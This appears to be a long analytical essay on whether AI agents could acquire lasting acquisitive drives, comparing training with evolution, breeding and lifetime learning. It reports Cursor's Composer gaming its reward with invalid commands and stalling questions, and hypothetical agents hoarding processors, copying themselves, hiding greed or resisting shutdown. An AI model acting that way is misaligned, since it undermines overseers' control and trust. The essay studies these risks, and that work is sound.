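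In reply, Pope points out that evolution has two loops. In the inner loop, an animal's brain learns throughout its life. At two updates a second, a human brain would make about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Death erases almost all of that learning. In the outer loop, natural selection slightly changes the mix of genes that will build the next brains. Human abilities grew rapidly once culture let each generation pass on some of what it had learned. AI developers don't have a comparable loss of learning to fix, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result.

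Distinguishing the two loops also changes what the human case shows about motives. The evolution comparison treats people as a system trained in the ancestral environment and deployed in the modern one. That would describe a hunter-gatherer brought to an office by time machine, but a modern office worker's brain started learning from scratch in a world that already had salaries and phones. In Pope's terms, ancestral and modern humans are different "training runs", so it is hardly surprising that they learned to want different things from different training data.

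*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a later essay on the same theme, adds that evolution produces a general plan for building an organism, while a training run produces an actual AI. The genome's counterpart would be a network's design and the settings of its learning algorithm. It would be very hard to make an AI want something specific by choosing only the design and settings, but no developer tries to do it that way.

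This fits the account of money as a learned reward. But the office worker inherited her innate reward signals almost unchanged from her ancestors, just as the rats that suddenly approached a salty lever had an unlearned need. The system that produces rewards lasted from the old environment to the new one. Its counterpart in AI training is the developer's scoring software and human raters, which don't accompany the model when it goes into use. The lifetime comparison therefore places the drives outside the trained model, which leaves open whether a model can have a lasting drive without that reward system.

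In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Pope said that brains and language models both acquire most of their abilities through prediction. Brains learn to predict sensations and language models learn to predict text, and a small amount of reinforcement learning then steers the resulting abilities. He acknowledged a related difference in timing, since human reward circuitry keeps training the brain throughout life, while language-model developers have usually added reinforcement learning at the end. In a footnote to the essay, he writes that this comparison is more informative than the one with evolution, but he calls that "a stupidly low bar".

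He illustrates his objection to the evolution comparison with an imaginary carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run the company use landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers' cars can catch fire too, but investigating EVO-Inc. would teach those manufacturers nothing about fuel tanks, and they might waste money on armour between the driver and the wheels. Hesse judged analogies by their causal relations because similar outcomes can have unrelated causes.

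Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was not persuaded by Pope's argument. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he argues that if a leading carmaker did fit landmines to its cars, we would learn something about how far to trust carmakers. Pope had also written that to repeat evolution's mistake, a developer would have to, among other things, deliberately create an inner learner and give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process. Mowshowitz thinks neither condition is necessary, because an inner learner could arise by accident and would only have to be better than the outer process at the things that matter.

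As a test, Mowshowitz then asks readers to imagine that civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and that people consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes. Learning this would surely make anyone less worried about AI, so what actually happened must be some reason for worry.

That is correct, but the reason may be very weak. By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose we start at even odds on the hypothesis that training generally produces systems that want something other than what their training rewarded, and think that human motives were 99% likely to turn out as they did if the hypothesis is true. If they were only 20% likely to turn out that way if it is false, the odds rise to almost 5 to 1. If evolution's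 two loops made them 95% likely to turn out that way even if it is false, the odds rise to 1.04 to 1, and our confidence goes from 50% to 51%.

Neither writer gives such figures, but Pope's account implies something like the second case, and I doubt it is far wrong about motives.

 A genome could hardly spell out a wish to spread genes in a brain that has yet to learn what genes are.

Mowshowitz has a better argument, which accepts Pope's description. If modern humans want different things because they learned from different data, then what a system wants depends heavily on the details of its training. This is little comfort, because developers keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods. The lifetime comparison therefore can't show whether AI systems in general will be acquisitive, since that depends on what each system's training rewarded.

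### When one long task resembles a lifetime

A model also adapts while it works. An agent that spends days on a project reads documents, tries things, and writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought). All of this enters its context, the text the model can use at one time. The agent might discover that a company's internal credits buy processor time and start saving them, without any change to its weights. If the context is like a lifetime, then the weights are like a genome, and training looks like evolution again.

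A commenter on Pope's essay suggested that long chains of thought on hard problems come close to meeting Pope's conditions for repeating evolution's mistake. Another commenter saw two differences from evolution. Gradient descent can adjust a model based on what its chain of thought contains, whereas natural selection cannot pass an animal's experiences to its offspring through genes. And a model starts each task already knowing a lot about human values, while a newborn has to learn about them.

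The first difference gives developers a way to correct greedy reasoning that evolution never had, but it works only if they use it and the written reasoning reflects what drives the behaviour. The second makes the weights an imperfect match for a genome, since they already contain most of what the model knows about money. Still, this version broadly resembles human retargeting, with a fixed disposition in the weights and a new object that the agent learns about from experience. The resemblance does not establish that the weights contain a drive, because an agent could equally save credits after working out that the project will need them.

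### Training as breeding

AI developers choose their training data and what earns a high score, but nobody controls the rewards in evolution or an ordinary human lifetime. A child's brain may reward bullying whatever the parents think of it. Supporters of comparing AI training to dog breeding consider the developers' control the decisive similarity. People bred dogs to behave well where dogs and people live together, not to reproduce successfully in every possible environment, and most dogs do behave well there. Gradient descent should be more precise than breeding because it adjusts each weight directly instead of relying on useful mutations. But good behavior at home might not be enough, because a superintelligent dog could fill the world with ideal owners and leave no place for us.

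Breeders decide what to select for, but competition might take that decision away from AI developers. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made this argument in 2023, and *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, describes it in order to oppose it. Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and multiply better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. He argues that AI systems meet all three, since there are many of them, some succeed, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. Because natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, he expects competition between companies and between countries to favour AI systems that deceive people and seek power.

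Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders of many kinds of dog kill aggressive animals or prevent them from mating, which makes the dogs meeker. Selection reliably produces selfishness only when it is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent chooses the winners. In their view, Hendrycks uses the broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. AI systems are domesticated in the sense that humans control their reproduction. For example, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

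Competition does not necessarily undo this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, as it has so many uses and its inner workings are obscure. But breeders knew nothing about DNA and still produced docile animals. (They also produced some poisonous potatoes.)

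Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous, as Boudry and Friederich stress. Some people breed dogs to attack, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Developers could also select for greed without noticing. Charles Darwin described "unconscious selection", in which people unintentionally change a breed by favouring certain animals. A company that always keeps the agent with the most completed tasks may favour one that reserves forty processors for every job, if the surplus occasionally prevents a failure and nobody charges for it.

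A selfish AI might also pretend to be docile so that developers keep it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Their reply works against Hendrycks, whose argument is about selection between models. But gradient descent could make a single model acquisitive before any customer has seen it. Selection between models would then remove it only if someone detected the acquisitiveness, and a model that hid it well might be kept.

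They agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, blind selection could favour those that acquire the most of these resources and resist being switched off. Acquisitiveness would then have much the same origin as in animals. But this selection would happen after humans had lost control of the copying, so it cannot explain how humans would lose control.

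### Which comparison keeps the causes of retargeting?

For a human drive to shift lastingly to a new target, a person needs continued reward and learning, suitable generalisation and some restraint. Comparing AI training to learning within a person's lifetime preserves the most important causal step, in which a reward makes something previously neutral attractive. This comparison is the best guide to how a model could come to seek a new kind of resource during training. After training, the rewards and weight changes normally stop, so the comparison no longer describes the same process.

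Comparing training to evolution has the opposite strengths. Innate drives survive a change of environment without being relearned, as a deployed model's dispositions would have to. But learning, not natural selection, attached human drives to money. The comparison can account for this only if learning within a context can also attach a model's drives to new targets.

The comparison with breeding is mainly relevant to the content of an AI's drives, because it draws attention to what developers reward and which models they keep. A sheepdog that rounds up children shows that a bred disposition can find a new target, but one would have to study the dog itself, rather than its breeding history, to learn how it comes to treat children like sheep.

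*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also recommends relying on direct evidence about AI rather than on the analogy with evolution. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, which is a reasonable starting point for predicting the next war. But it would be absurd to estimate casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine that way, because even poor evidence about that war is more informative than a fact about wars in general. The essay allows that evolution may have been a sensible guide to AI in 2005, when there was little else to go on, but researchers can now train models and observe how they behave in unfamiliar situations.

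One commenter on the essay restated the original worry without mentioning evolution. Low training error does not show how a network achieves it, so we cannot confidently predict what the network will do in other situations without studying it further. On this view, evolution is one of several illustrations of the problem, and experiments on trained models are better ones.

The war example has a limit, because experiments cover only the models researchers have tested, in situations they could set up. A future system with far more access than any test can safely provide is more like the next war than the current one. But recent wars are still a better guide to the next war than ancient ones are. Similarly, the behaviour of today's agents should count for more than the history of our species.

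## Can an AI have a lasting drive without an innate reward system?

A person's reward circuits keep working in new situations. A fisherman who becomes an accountant still gets hungry and still feels a little pleasure when someone he admires looks pleased with him, and these signals gradually change what he wants from the new job. A language model's reward signal comes from the developers' scoring software and human raters, which don't go with the model after training.

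Sceptics of the comparison can raise the serious objection that a deployed model has nothing that works like an animal's drive. An animal's drive responds to need, as it did when salt-starved rats approached a lever they had avoided the day before. It also produces the signals from which the animal learns to want new things, and it weakens when the animal has had enough. A deployed model never runs short of anything and receives no reward, and experience doesn't change its weights. If it reserves forty processors, sceptics can argue that this is a habit left over from training, not a drive.

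### Where the reward goes

The objection is right about where the reward is. In policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, a model in situation s takes an action a and receives a score R. The algorithm then changes the weights, written θ:

θ ← θ + ηR∇log π(a|s)

The policy, π(a|s), is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s. ∇log π(a|s) gives the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely, and η is a small number that sets the step size. A higher positive score moves the weights further in that direction, a negative score moves them in the opposite direction, and a score of zero leaves them unchanged.

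In a simple example, a model has one weight, θ, and chooses whether to reserve spare processors or only as many as the job needs. It reserves spares with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), so θ = 0 means 50%. For that choice, ∇log π is 1 minus the probability, or 0.5 at the start. If the model reserves spares and the job succeeds, R = 1. With η = 1, which is far larger than a real step, θ then rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A second success with spares raises θ to about 0.88 and the probability to 71%.

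If the developers now release the model, it will choose by computing 1/(1 + e^−0.88), which gives 71%. R appears in the update but not in this calculation.

By the same arithmetic, training tends to make the model acquisitive only if spare processors raise its average score. Jobs that succeed without spares also earn R = 1, and they push θ down. Averaged over many attempts, the push towards spares is proportional to the average score with them minus the average score without them. If spares never help, the pushes cancel on average and the model develops no preference for them.

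Alexander Turner, whose Pac-Man example illustrated instrumental convergence, brought the point about reward into the AI safety debate with *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay on his blog, TurnTrout. He credits conversations with Quintin Pope, and admits that he wrote a doctorate on reinforcement learning while still believing the textbook picture of an agent that tries to maximise reward. He proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that took place in the robot just before each press, and those concerned rubbish and bins. The robot has never been rewarded for pressing the button itself, so training has given it no reason to seize the button.

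Turner was arguing against the fear that AI systems will crave their own reward signal, but his argument also explains how a model could come to want something else. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. A model could learn to seek spare computing power in the same way, if getting it went along with earning reward in training. The sceptic infers that nothing like a drive remains after training because the reward signal is gone. Turner also holds that the signal is gone, but his account suggests that whatever it built into the model remains.

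In 2023, Turner limited the essay's claim to policy-gradient methods that adjust behaviour directly, without planning on a learned model of the world. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern disagreed more broadly, arguing that many reinforcement learning algorithms do produce agents that aim at reward. In a later post on TurnTrout, Turner withdrew his argument that an agent early in training could not yet have the concept of reward, because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward-seeking models are more likely than he did in 2022, though he still thinks training will not produce them by default. Even if a model did seek high scores, that goal would be in its weights like any other, and the deployed policy still would not contain R.

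### What happens to a token's value

In the earlier example, three pairings with food raised a token's value to 0.875, with a learning rate α of 0.5. Its value after that depends on whether the reward and the learning each continue. The table shows the token's value over two more encounters, along with the value of a new token that starts at zero and does not resemble the old one.

| | Old token after one encounter | Old token after two | New token after two |
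|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stops, learning continues | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Learning stops | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Both continue | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

The top row describes an animal whose tokens no longer buy food, and its interest in them fades. The middle row describes a deployed model with fixed weights. When the learning rate α is 0, the rule V ← V + α(r − V) leaves V unchanged whatever the reward is. A language model doesn't store the value of processors as a single number, but its weights also stay the same without updates.

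So a frozen model cannot come to value new objects as an animal does, by encountering them and then being rewarded. A new token that happens to look like the old one might start at 0.6, but experience could not then raise or lower that value. The model's existing preferences don't fade either. An animal eventually loses interest in a token that brings no reward, through the same learning process that made the token interesting. That process stops when a model is frozen, so a useless habit will last until the developers retrain or retire the model.

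Freezing may also occur in human drives. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes suggests that some social feelings last because the brain stops revising them in certain situations. On his account, people learn to recognise another person's distress when that person is present. When nobody is there, the learning rate for this recognition drops to zero, but the recognition keeps working, so we go on caring about absent friends and can even care about aliens we will never meet. Phobias may persist in a similar way. If the thought of a spider triggers fear, and that fear counts as confirmation, then meeting thousands of harmless spiders may not correct the fear.

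Byrnes calls this account oversimplified and incomplete, and the circuits are hypothetical. It does show that a stored response can apply to new targets without being relearned for each one. In a person, however, the stored response triggers live reward signals in a brain that is otherwise still learning, while in a frozen model it affects only what the model does next.

People can also consult the live signals when they meet a strange moral problem. They can think about it for days, and each time they imagine an outcome, their social instincts react to it. Byrnes expects that a future AI whose desires had stopped updating would have nothing equivalent, so it might settle on a preference almost at random, sit idle, or form new concepts and feel nothing about them. A reader replied that models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions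 that come from human writing and later training. The reader seems right that the frozen weights of today's models can hold plenty of guidance, though they can't correct that guidance if it is wrong.

### What a frozen model can learn from its context

A model with fixed weights can still learn within a session, but *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a second conversation normally starts with no memory of the first. Byrnes distinguishes learning about the world from learning what to want. Being told that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes what you believe and may change what you do, but it doesn't change what you want.

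That is enough for a limited kind of retargeting. The agent that saves its company's credits because they buy processor time could work this way. It was never rewarded for getting credits, so its attraction to them would come from a fact in its context and a disposition already in its weights. If the agent later reads that the company has abolished the credits, the attraction should vanish at once, whereas a person who has spent years accumulating something may find it hard to stop.

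Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn in this way. In *You can’t imitation learn how to continual learn*, from March 2026, Byrnes imagines a language model trained on text with all traces of linear algebra removed. He predicts that it could not build on the subject even with the textbooks in its context, because each concept depends on several others and the model would process every new word with the same weights that had failed to make sense of the previous page. Other researchers replied that a model can write itself explanatory notes and read them at the next step, and that the intermediate results it keeps from earlier text can achieve much of what updating the weights would. Byrnes said nobody had run the experiment.

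This disagreement matters less for acquisitiveness, because credits, passwords and permissions are much simpler than eigenvectors and are common in the training data. Frozen weights might prevent a model from understanding a radically new kind of resource, but an agent in an ordinary office is unlikely to encounter one.

### When learning continues after release

Some models do learn from use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from users' interactions with the model, converts their responses into reward signals, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with the previous version,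 users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. For Tab, an earlier model that suggests code as people type, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next.

Composer is therefore in the bottom row of the table, where reward and learning both continue and new things can gain value. It has learned some unwelcome habits. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model issued an invalid command, but gave failed tasks a negative score. Composer learned to avoid this penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward function.

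Composer learned both habits from live reward, and neither was acquisitive. If anything, it learned to do too little. If the reward had depended on speed and processors had been free, the same five-hour cycle might have taught it to reserve as many as it could. Continued learning restores the mechanism by which animals find new targets, but the targets depend on what the reward favours.

Composer's situation also differs from an animal's. Cursor pools the reactions of many users, and one update changes the model for all of them, so a copy working on one person's code learns nothing from that work until a new version replaces it. And while nobody can rewrite an animal's hypothalamus, Cursor can rewrite Composer's reward function when it dislikes the results, as it did in both cases.

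Another line of work tries to preserve what a model has learned from its context. In *Cortex*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) start with a model that performs better when given certain notes. The model writes questions that the notes might help answer, then answers them using the notes. The researchers train parts added to the network until the model gives much the same answers without the notes, and measure how much of the improvement remains. After 50 factual corrections made one after another, a model with 14 billion weights retained 88.9% of the improvement and 99.8% of its performance on other questions. For a model that scores 20% without notes and 80% with them, retaining 88.9% of the improvement would mean scoring about 73% without them.

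Cortex has no reward signal in the usual sense, because the model learns to imitate how it behaves when it is better informed. For tasks where an agent acts in a simulated environment, however, Zhang and colleagues keep only the successful attempts, and this filter partly serves as a reward. They also use the method to give the model a lasting persona, a character it has learned to enact.

Such a method could give the agent that saves credits something closer to the human love of money. The agent began saving because it read in its notes that credits buy processor time. After consolidation, it might save them without seeing the notes, and keep doing so even after the company abolished credits and the original reason was gone. This is a conjecture, because the 88.9% figure comes from factual corrections, and remembering a fact is simpler than acquiring a want. But it shows how a means could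 become something like an end without any inner reward system.

Stored text can also change an agent. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2026) found that agents' safety training could weaken as they accumulated memories, even in agents built on strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. This makes testing harder. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that evaluators now test a fixed snapshot and assume that people will use that same version.

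Continued learning might push models towards acquisitiveness in particular. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay, compares the effect of continued learning on models with the effect of jobs on people. Lawyers who bill by the hour may become less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulation. Developers can choose training tasks with a model's character in mind, but customers choose tasks because they need the work done. The essay also suggests that an agent might reflect on several narrow values and replace them with one broader value, as some people move from everyday moral intuitions to utilitarianism. An agent with separate habits of keeping spare memory, old passwords and unspent credits could conceivably develop a general preference for having options.

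The essay borrows a further argument from the researcher Alex Mallen. If many copies of an agent share a memory, the values most likely to spread through it are those that give a copy a motive to influence later copies. An agent that wants lasting influence has such a motive, while one that merely likes tidy code probably doesn't. This is a reason to expect learning agents to drift towards acquisitiveness rather than in a random direction. But the argument assumes that at least one copy already wants influence, so it explains how acquisitiveness would spread but not how it would arise.

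### The case that AI has no appetite for power

Several well-known sceptics think an AI would have no source for a lasting drive. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our violent primate history. Intelligence helps an animal get what it wants, but it does not create the wish to dominate "any more than horns do". For example, female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection.

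LeCun still expects people to remain in charge. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares future AI to a staff of research assistants who may be cleverer than the scientist they work for, and says "we will still be their boss". But he does expect AI to have drives. He wrote in a post, reported by Futurism, that evolution had hardwired people for dominance or submission, and that AI assistants would have hardwired drives too. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), complains that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

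They are right that intelligence alone does not make anything want power. But natural selection may not be the only process that can create that desire. Policy-gradient training would also create it, to a small degree, if agents with spare resources scored higher. LeCun's word "hardwired" also suggests that engineers will decide what an AI wants, but engineers decide how to score it, and an algorithm finds the weights.

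Dominance is also narrower than acquisitiveness. Pinker once remarked that women are an advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer. Maarten Boudry, who wrote *The Selfish Machine* with Friederich, quotes this with approval in an essay for Human Progress, but adds in a footnote that women still have a strong instinct for self-preservation and will not let anyone tamper with their goals. An AI agent could likewise hoard processors without wanting to rule anyone.

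Boudry's essay on self-preservation disputes the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Boudry replies that a chess program has the goal of checkmate in some loose sense, yet no chess program resists being unplugged one move before it wins. Its goal covers one game, or perhaps one move. Evolved creatures have goals that persist from one situation to the next, and he sees no reason for AI systems to have such goals unless we breed them by blind selection. He recommends giving them conditional, time-bounded goals, such as "do this while you are running, and subject to further instructions". He would also consider a rule that sets the reward to zero if the system ever resists shutdown.

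This is sensible advice to designers, but the rule would do less than Boudry hopes. In the basic policy-gradient update, a reward of zero leaves the weights unchanged. Resistance becomes less likely only if it gets a negative score or cooperation gets a higher one, and only if the model resists during training and the scoring detects it. After release, there is no reward to set to zero. Designers can put an instruction to accept shutdown in the deployed model's context, but whether the model follows it depends on the weights.

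Time limits leave a similar gap. A goal may end with the session, but the weights that produced the behaviour will still be there when the next one starts. An agent can hoard processors for ten minutes in every job without having a goal that lasts longer than ten minutes. Boudry's argument works best against an AI that plots for years to stay switched on and is much weaker against an agent with bad habits. He accepts that current agents are erratic enough to be risky with access to someone's email or bank account.

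### The restraint that goes missing too

Byrnes starts from the same missing circuits but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien*, from December 2025, he argues that Approval Reward, his hypothetical innate signal that makes other people's approval rewarding, also restrains most of us. He estimates that about 99% of people are intrinsically motivated to follow and enforce norms. In his view, institutions work because nearly all police officers, judges and tax inspectors belong to that majority and can deal with the rest. Checks and balances would not be enough in a society of capable people without this motivation.

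A reinforcement-learning agent would have nothing like Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it into the reward function, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do that. Rewarding good conduct is not a substitute. Byrnes expects that if someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever they noticed a robot following the rules, the robot would learn to want to be noticed following them, and would break them when nobody was watching.

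One commenter found this too gloomy, since developers seem able to build sophisticated systems that don't ruthlessly maximise anything. Byrnes answered with AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level, which he regards as a ruthless maximiser. Boudry's harmless chess engine and Byrnes's alarming Go program are much the same kind of thing. Boudry stresses that such a program ignores everything outside the game, including whether it gets unplugged, while Byrnes stresses that within the game it will sacrifice any piece or position that isn't worth keeping. Which view matters more for an AI agent depends on how much of the world it can act on in pursuing its goal. For an agent with access to a company's computers, that includes the processors, the passwords and possibly its own off switch.

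Language models are a different case because they learn largely by imitating people, and so pick up some of the behaviour that approval produces. Optimists find this reassuring, while pessimists call the imitated restraint fake or brittle. Byrnes takes no side, as he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level general intelligence. Today's agents fall between his cases because developers train them first by imitation and then add reinforcement learning. An artificial Approval Reward might not solve the problem either. When a reader worried that a capable AI might learn to fool people into approving of it, Byrnes said he also had strong concerns of that sort.

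Byrnes's argument supports the comparison with human acquisitiveness less than it may seem to. The ruthless agents he fears would take resources because their plans required them, which is instrumental convergence rather than a drive that has found a new object. They would also lack one of the main human reasons for accumulating wealth, the pursuit of status. In a reply to a comment, Byrnes traces the pursuit of prestige mostly to Approval Reward and the pursuit of dominance to a separate social drive. An agent with neither would not seek wealth to raise its standing among others. The human comparison may therefore lead us to overestimate both such a system's appetite for wealth and its restraint.

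### Which conditions fail

A model with frozen weights clearly does not meet two of the four conditions for lasting retargeting, continued reward and continued learning. That rules out the animal version of the persistence claim, in which experience with a new object makes it attractive and further experience keeps it attractive. A weaker version still holds, because a stored disposition does not fade and can extend to new objects that resemble the old ones or that the context connects with them. The objection that AI lacks reward circuitry largely does not apply to models like Composer, which continue to receive rewards and updates.

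It is less certain that a model will restrain itself. No model has an equivalent of a full stomach, so any limits on how much it takes must come from its instructions, its training or its imitation of people. If those limits fail, a model that already has a habit of taking too much will take more, but the failure doesn't create the habit.

Whether the weights are frozen hardly affects the content claim. Boudry, LeCun and Pinker do weaken it as a default assumption, because a model inherits no appetite for possessions, so anyone who says it has one must point to something in its training that favoured taking more than the task required. Even if training did produce such a habit, a frozen model would show it in a new setting only if the network treated the new resource like the old one, which depends on how the network generalises, not on whether it has a reward system.

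## Do acquisitive habits learned in training carry over to new situations or break down?

An agent may learn to reserve spare processors on one company's computers and later process invoices for another company. The habit is still in its weights and will not fade without further training. How it affects the agent's behaviour in the new job depends on what the network learned to respond to and how much of the agent's behaviour comes from habit.

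### Stored answers and fresh planning

A chess program can choose a move by working through the possible continuations and picking the one that ends best. Another program may have learned from millions of games what good moves look like, so it can choose one without looking ahead. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge calls the first method direct optimisation and the second amortised optimisation. The second is "amortised" because the computation used to learn from those games is spread over all the later moves, each of which takes little further computation.

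A direct optimiser that finds itself in situation s calculates

a = argmaxₐ U(s, a)

U(s, a) is how well things would turn out if it took action a, and argmax picks the action for which U is highest. An amortised optimiser does most of its work beforehand:

In training: θ* = argmin_θ Σᵢ L(f_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

In use: a = f_θ*(s)

The training line searches for weights θ that bring the network f's answers close to the actions aᵢ that succeeded in past situations sᵢ, and L measures how far off the answers are. In reinforcement learning there is no list of successful actions, so a method such as the policy-gradient update replaces L. The line for use contains no U. The agent gives the answer that its training made likely, without working out whether that answer would help this time. A stored rule used in place of fresh planning is an amortized heuristic.

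If the invoice agent were purely a planner, it would work out that spare processors don't help with invoices and leave them alone, however often it had reserved them in training. It might also find a way of gaining resources that never appeared in training, because a planner's behaviour can depart without limit from its past behaviour. Millidge expects an agent made of stored rules, by contrast, to stay close to its past behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and doubts that current networks can generalise accurately very far from their training.

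According to the research that Millidge summarises, people rely on stored responses when a task is familiar or they have too much on their minds, and plan when the task is new and they have the energy. He thinks advanced AI will probably also do both but rely mostly on stored responses, though he is quite uncertain about this. When he wrote, language models came closest to planning when prompted to reason step by step. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, so today's agents plan considerably more.

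An agent that combines habit with planning could be acquisitive in a way that an agent with only one of them could not, because habit might set the goal and planning might find ways to reach it. The Brelands' raccoon could only rub its coins together, but a person who compares salaries out of habit can spend ten years planning a career around the comparison. Likewise, an agent that has learned to treat extra computing power as desirable could work out how to order it from a new supplier.

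### One habit in three new settings

Suppose the agent was trained to run jobs on a shared computer cluster, where it could type a command to reserve processors. Jobs with spare processors crashed less often, so reserving them raised its score. The agent did not need to distinguish between the command, computing power, and spare capacity of any kind, because responding to any of these would produce the same behaviour on the cluster, though not in other settings.

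| What the habit responds to | A trivial job on the same cluster | A cloud account with a budget | An office where staff grant access rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reservation command | Reserves processors that sit idle | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Computing power | Reserves processors that sit idle | Rents extra servers | Does nothing |
| Spare capacity of any kind | Reserves processors that sit idle | Rents extra servers and asks for a bigger budget | Collects permissions it has no use for |

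In three of the nine cases nothing triggers the habit, and in another three it is triggered but only wastes some electricity. Only the bottom row, where money or access takes the place of the original object, comes close to human retargeting. A habit could also respond to something more superficial than any of these, such as the word "reserve", in which case an agent might book forty restaurant seats for a party of four.

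Researchers saw learned behaviour go wrong in games long before they worried about office agents. The agent that collected keys and ignored chests was trained on a reasonable score but learned the wrong goal from it, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a different failure in a boat-racing game, where the agent learned that it could score more by circling the checkpoints for ever than by finishing the race. In that case the score itself was flawed, so the agent went wrong without being put in a new situation.

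Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argued in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that AI systems more capable than people could learn goals that generalise beyond their training, and then seek power to pursue them. In that scenario the goals generalise, and power is still a means of achieving them.

### From taking power to valuing it

Alexander Turner proposed in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* (2024) that the desire for power might itself generalise. He starts from the premises that people will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably and without supervision, and that doing so will reinforce and generalise whatever behaviour completes tasks. Neither premise is very controversial, since developers say they are trying to do roughly this.

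Turner's next premise is that many tasks involve gaining power, in a broad sense that includes money and computing time, so training will repeatedly reinforce systems for gaining power. How often this happens depends on the tasks. Running a simulated business rewards an agent for accumulating cash, while answering customers' emails hardly rewards it for accumulating anything.

The argument depends mostly on its last premise. Turner thinks the circuits that training strengthens will probably prioritize gaining power for the AI itself, not only for the user. He compares this with flattery. Developers train chatbots to produce answers that people approve of, and because agreeing with people tends to win approval, chatbots end up agreeing too much. The comparison is partly fair, but raters were scoring approval in every one of those conversations, whereas power helps with only some tasks, and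 only up to a point.

Suppose spare processors raise an agent's chance of success by 20 percentage points on 70% of training jobs and make no difference on the other 30%. If taking them carries no penalty, an agent that always takes them scores as well as one that takes them only when they help. Training on that score therefore doesn't favor the more selective agent, and always taking spares is the simpler rule.

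Now suppose the agent loses 0.05 points for each reservation and earns 1 point for a success. Taking spares on the jobs where they help gains 0.7 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.105 points per job on average. Skipping them on the remaining jobs avoids a loss of only 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. The incentive to take spares when they help is seven times as large as the incentive to skip them when they don't, so the agent may well learn to take spares long before it learns when not to.

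This supports the idea that training could produce a habit of taking too much wherever resources are easy to get. It does not show that the agent would value resources for their own sake, which would mean giving something up to keep a resource it had no use for, a sacrifice that lowers the score in training. Turner's examples range between this habit and valuing resources for their own sake. In the mildest, an agent buys slightly more computing time than it needs, which he regards as more of a statistical bias than a motive. The most dangerous is an agent that copies itself to another cluster "just in case" and explains that this will help it serve the user.

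Turner points out that ordinary supervision would struggle to separate these motives. An agent may take processors to do the user's job or because it likes having them. The action is the same in both cases, so rewarding it may strengthen either motive. Turner would like feedback that depends on what is happening inside the network. An easier, partial remedy would be to include many training tasks where taking extra resources has a drawback and no benefit, since the two motives lead to different actions on those tasks.

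One commenter on the essay saw no difference between this supposed taste for power and ordinary instrumental convergence. He compared buying spare computing time to buying insurance, which usually turns out to be unnecessary, but said an agent that never did it would be a bad agent. He added that if part of the network "intrinsically" wants power, that matters no more than a muscle "wanting" to contract. According to a reader who relayed Turner's reply, Turner meant that the agent as a whole would have the desire, and that its components would not be carrying out some larger plan. The commenter said he could not follow this.

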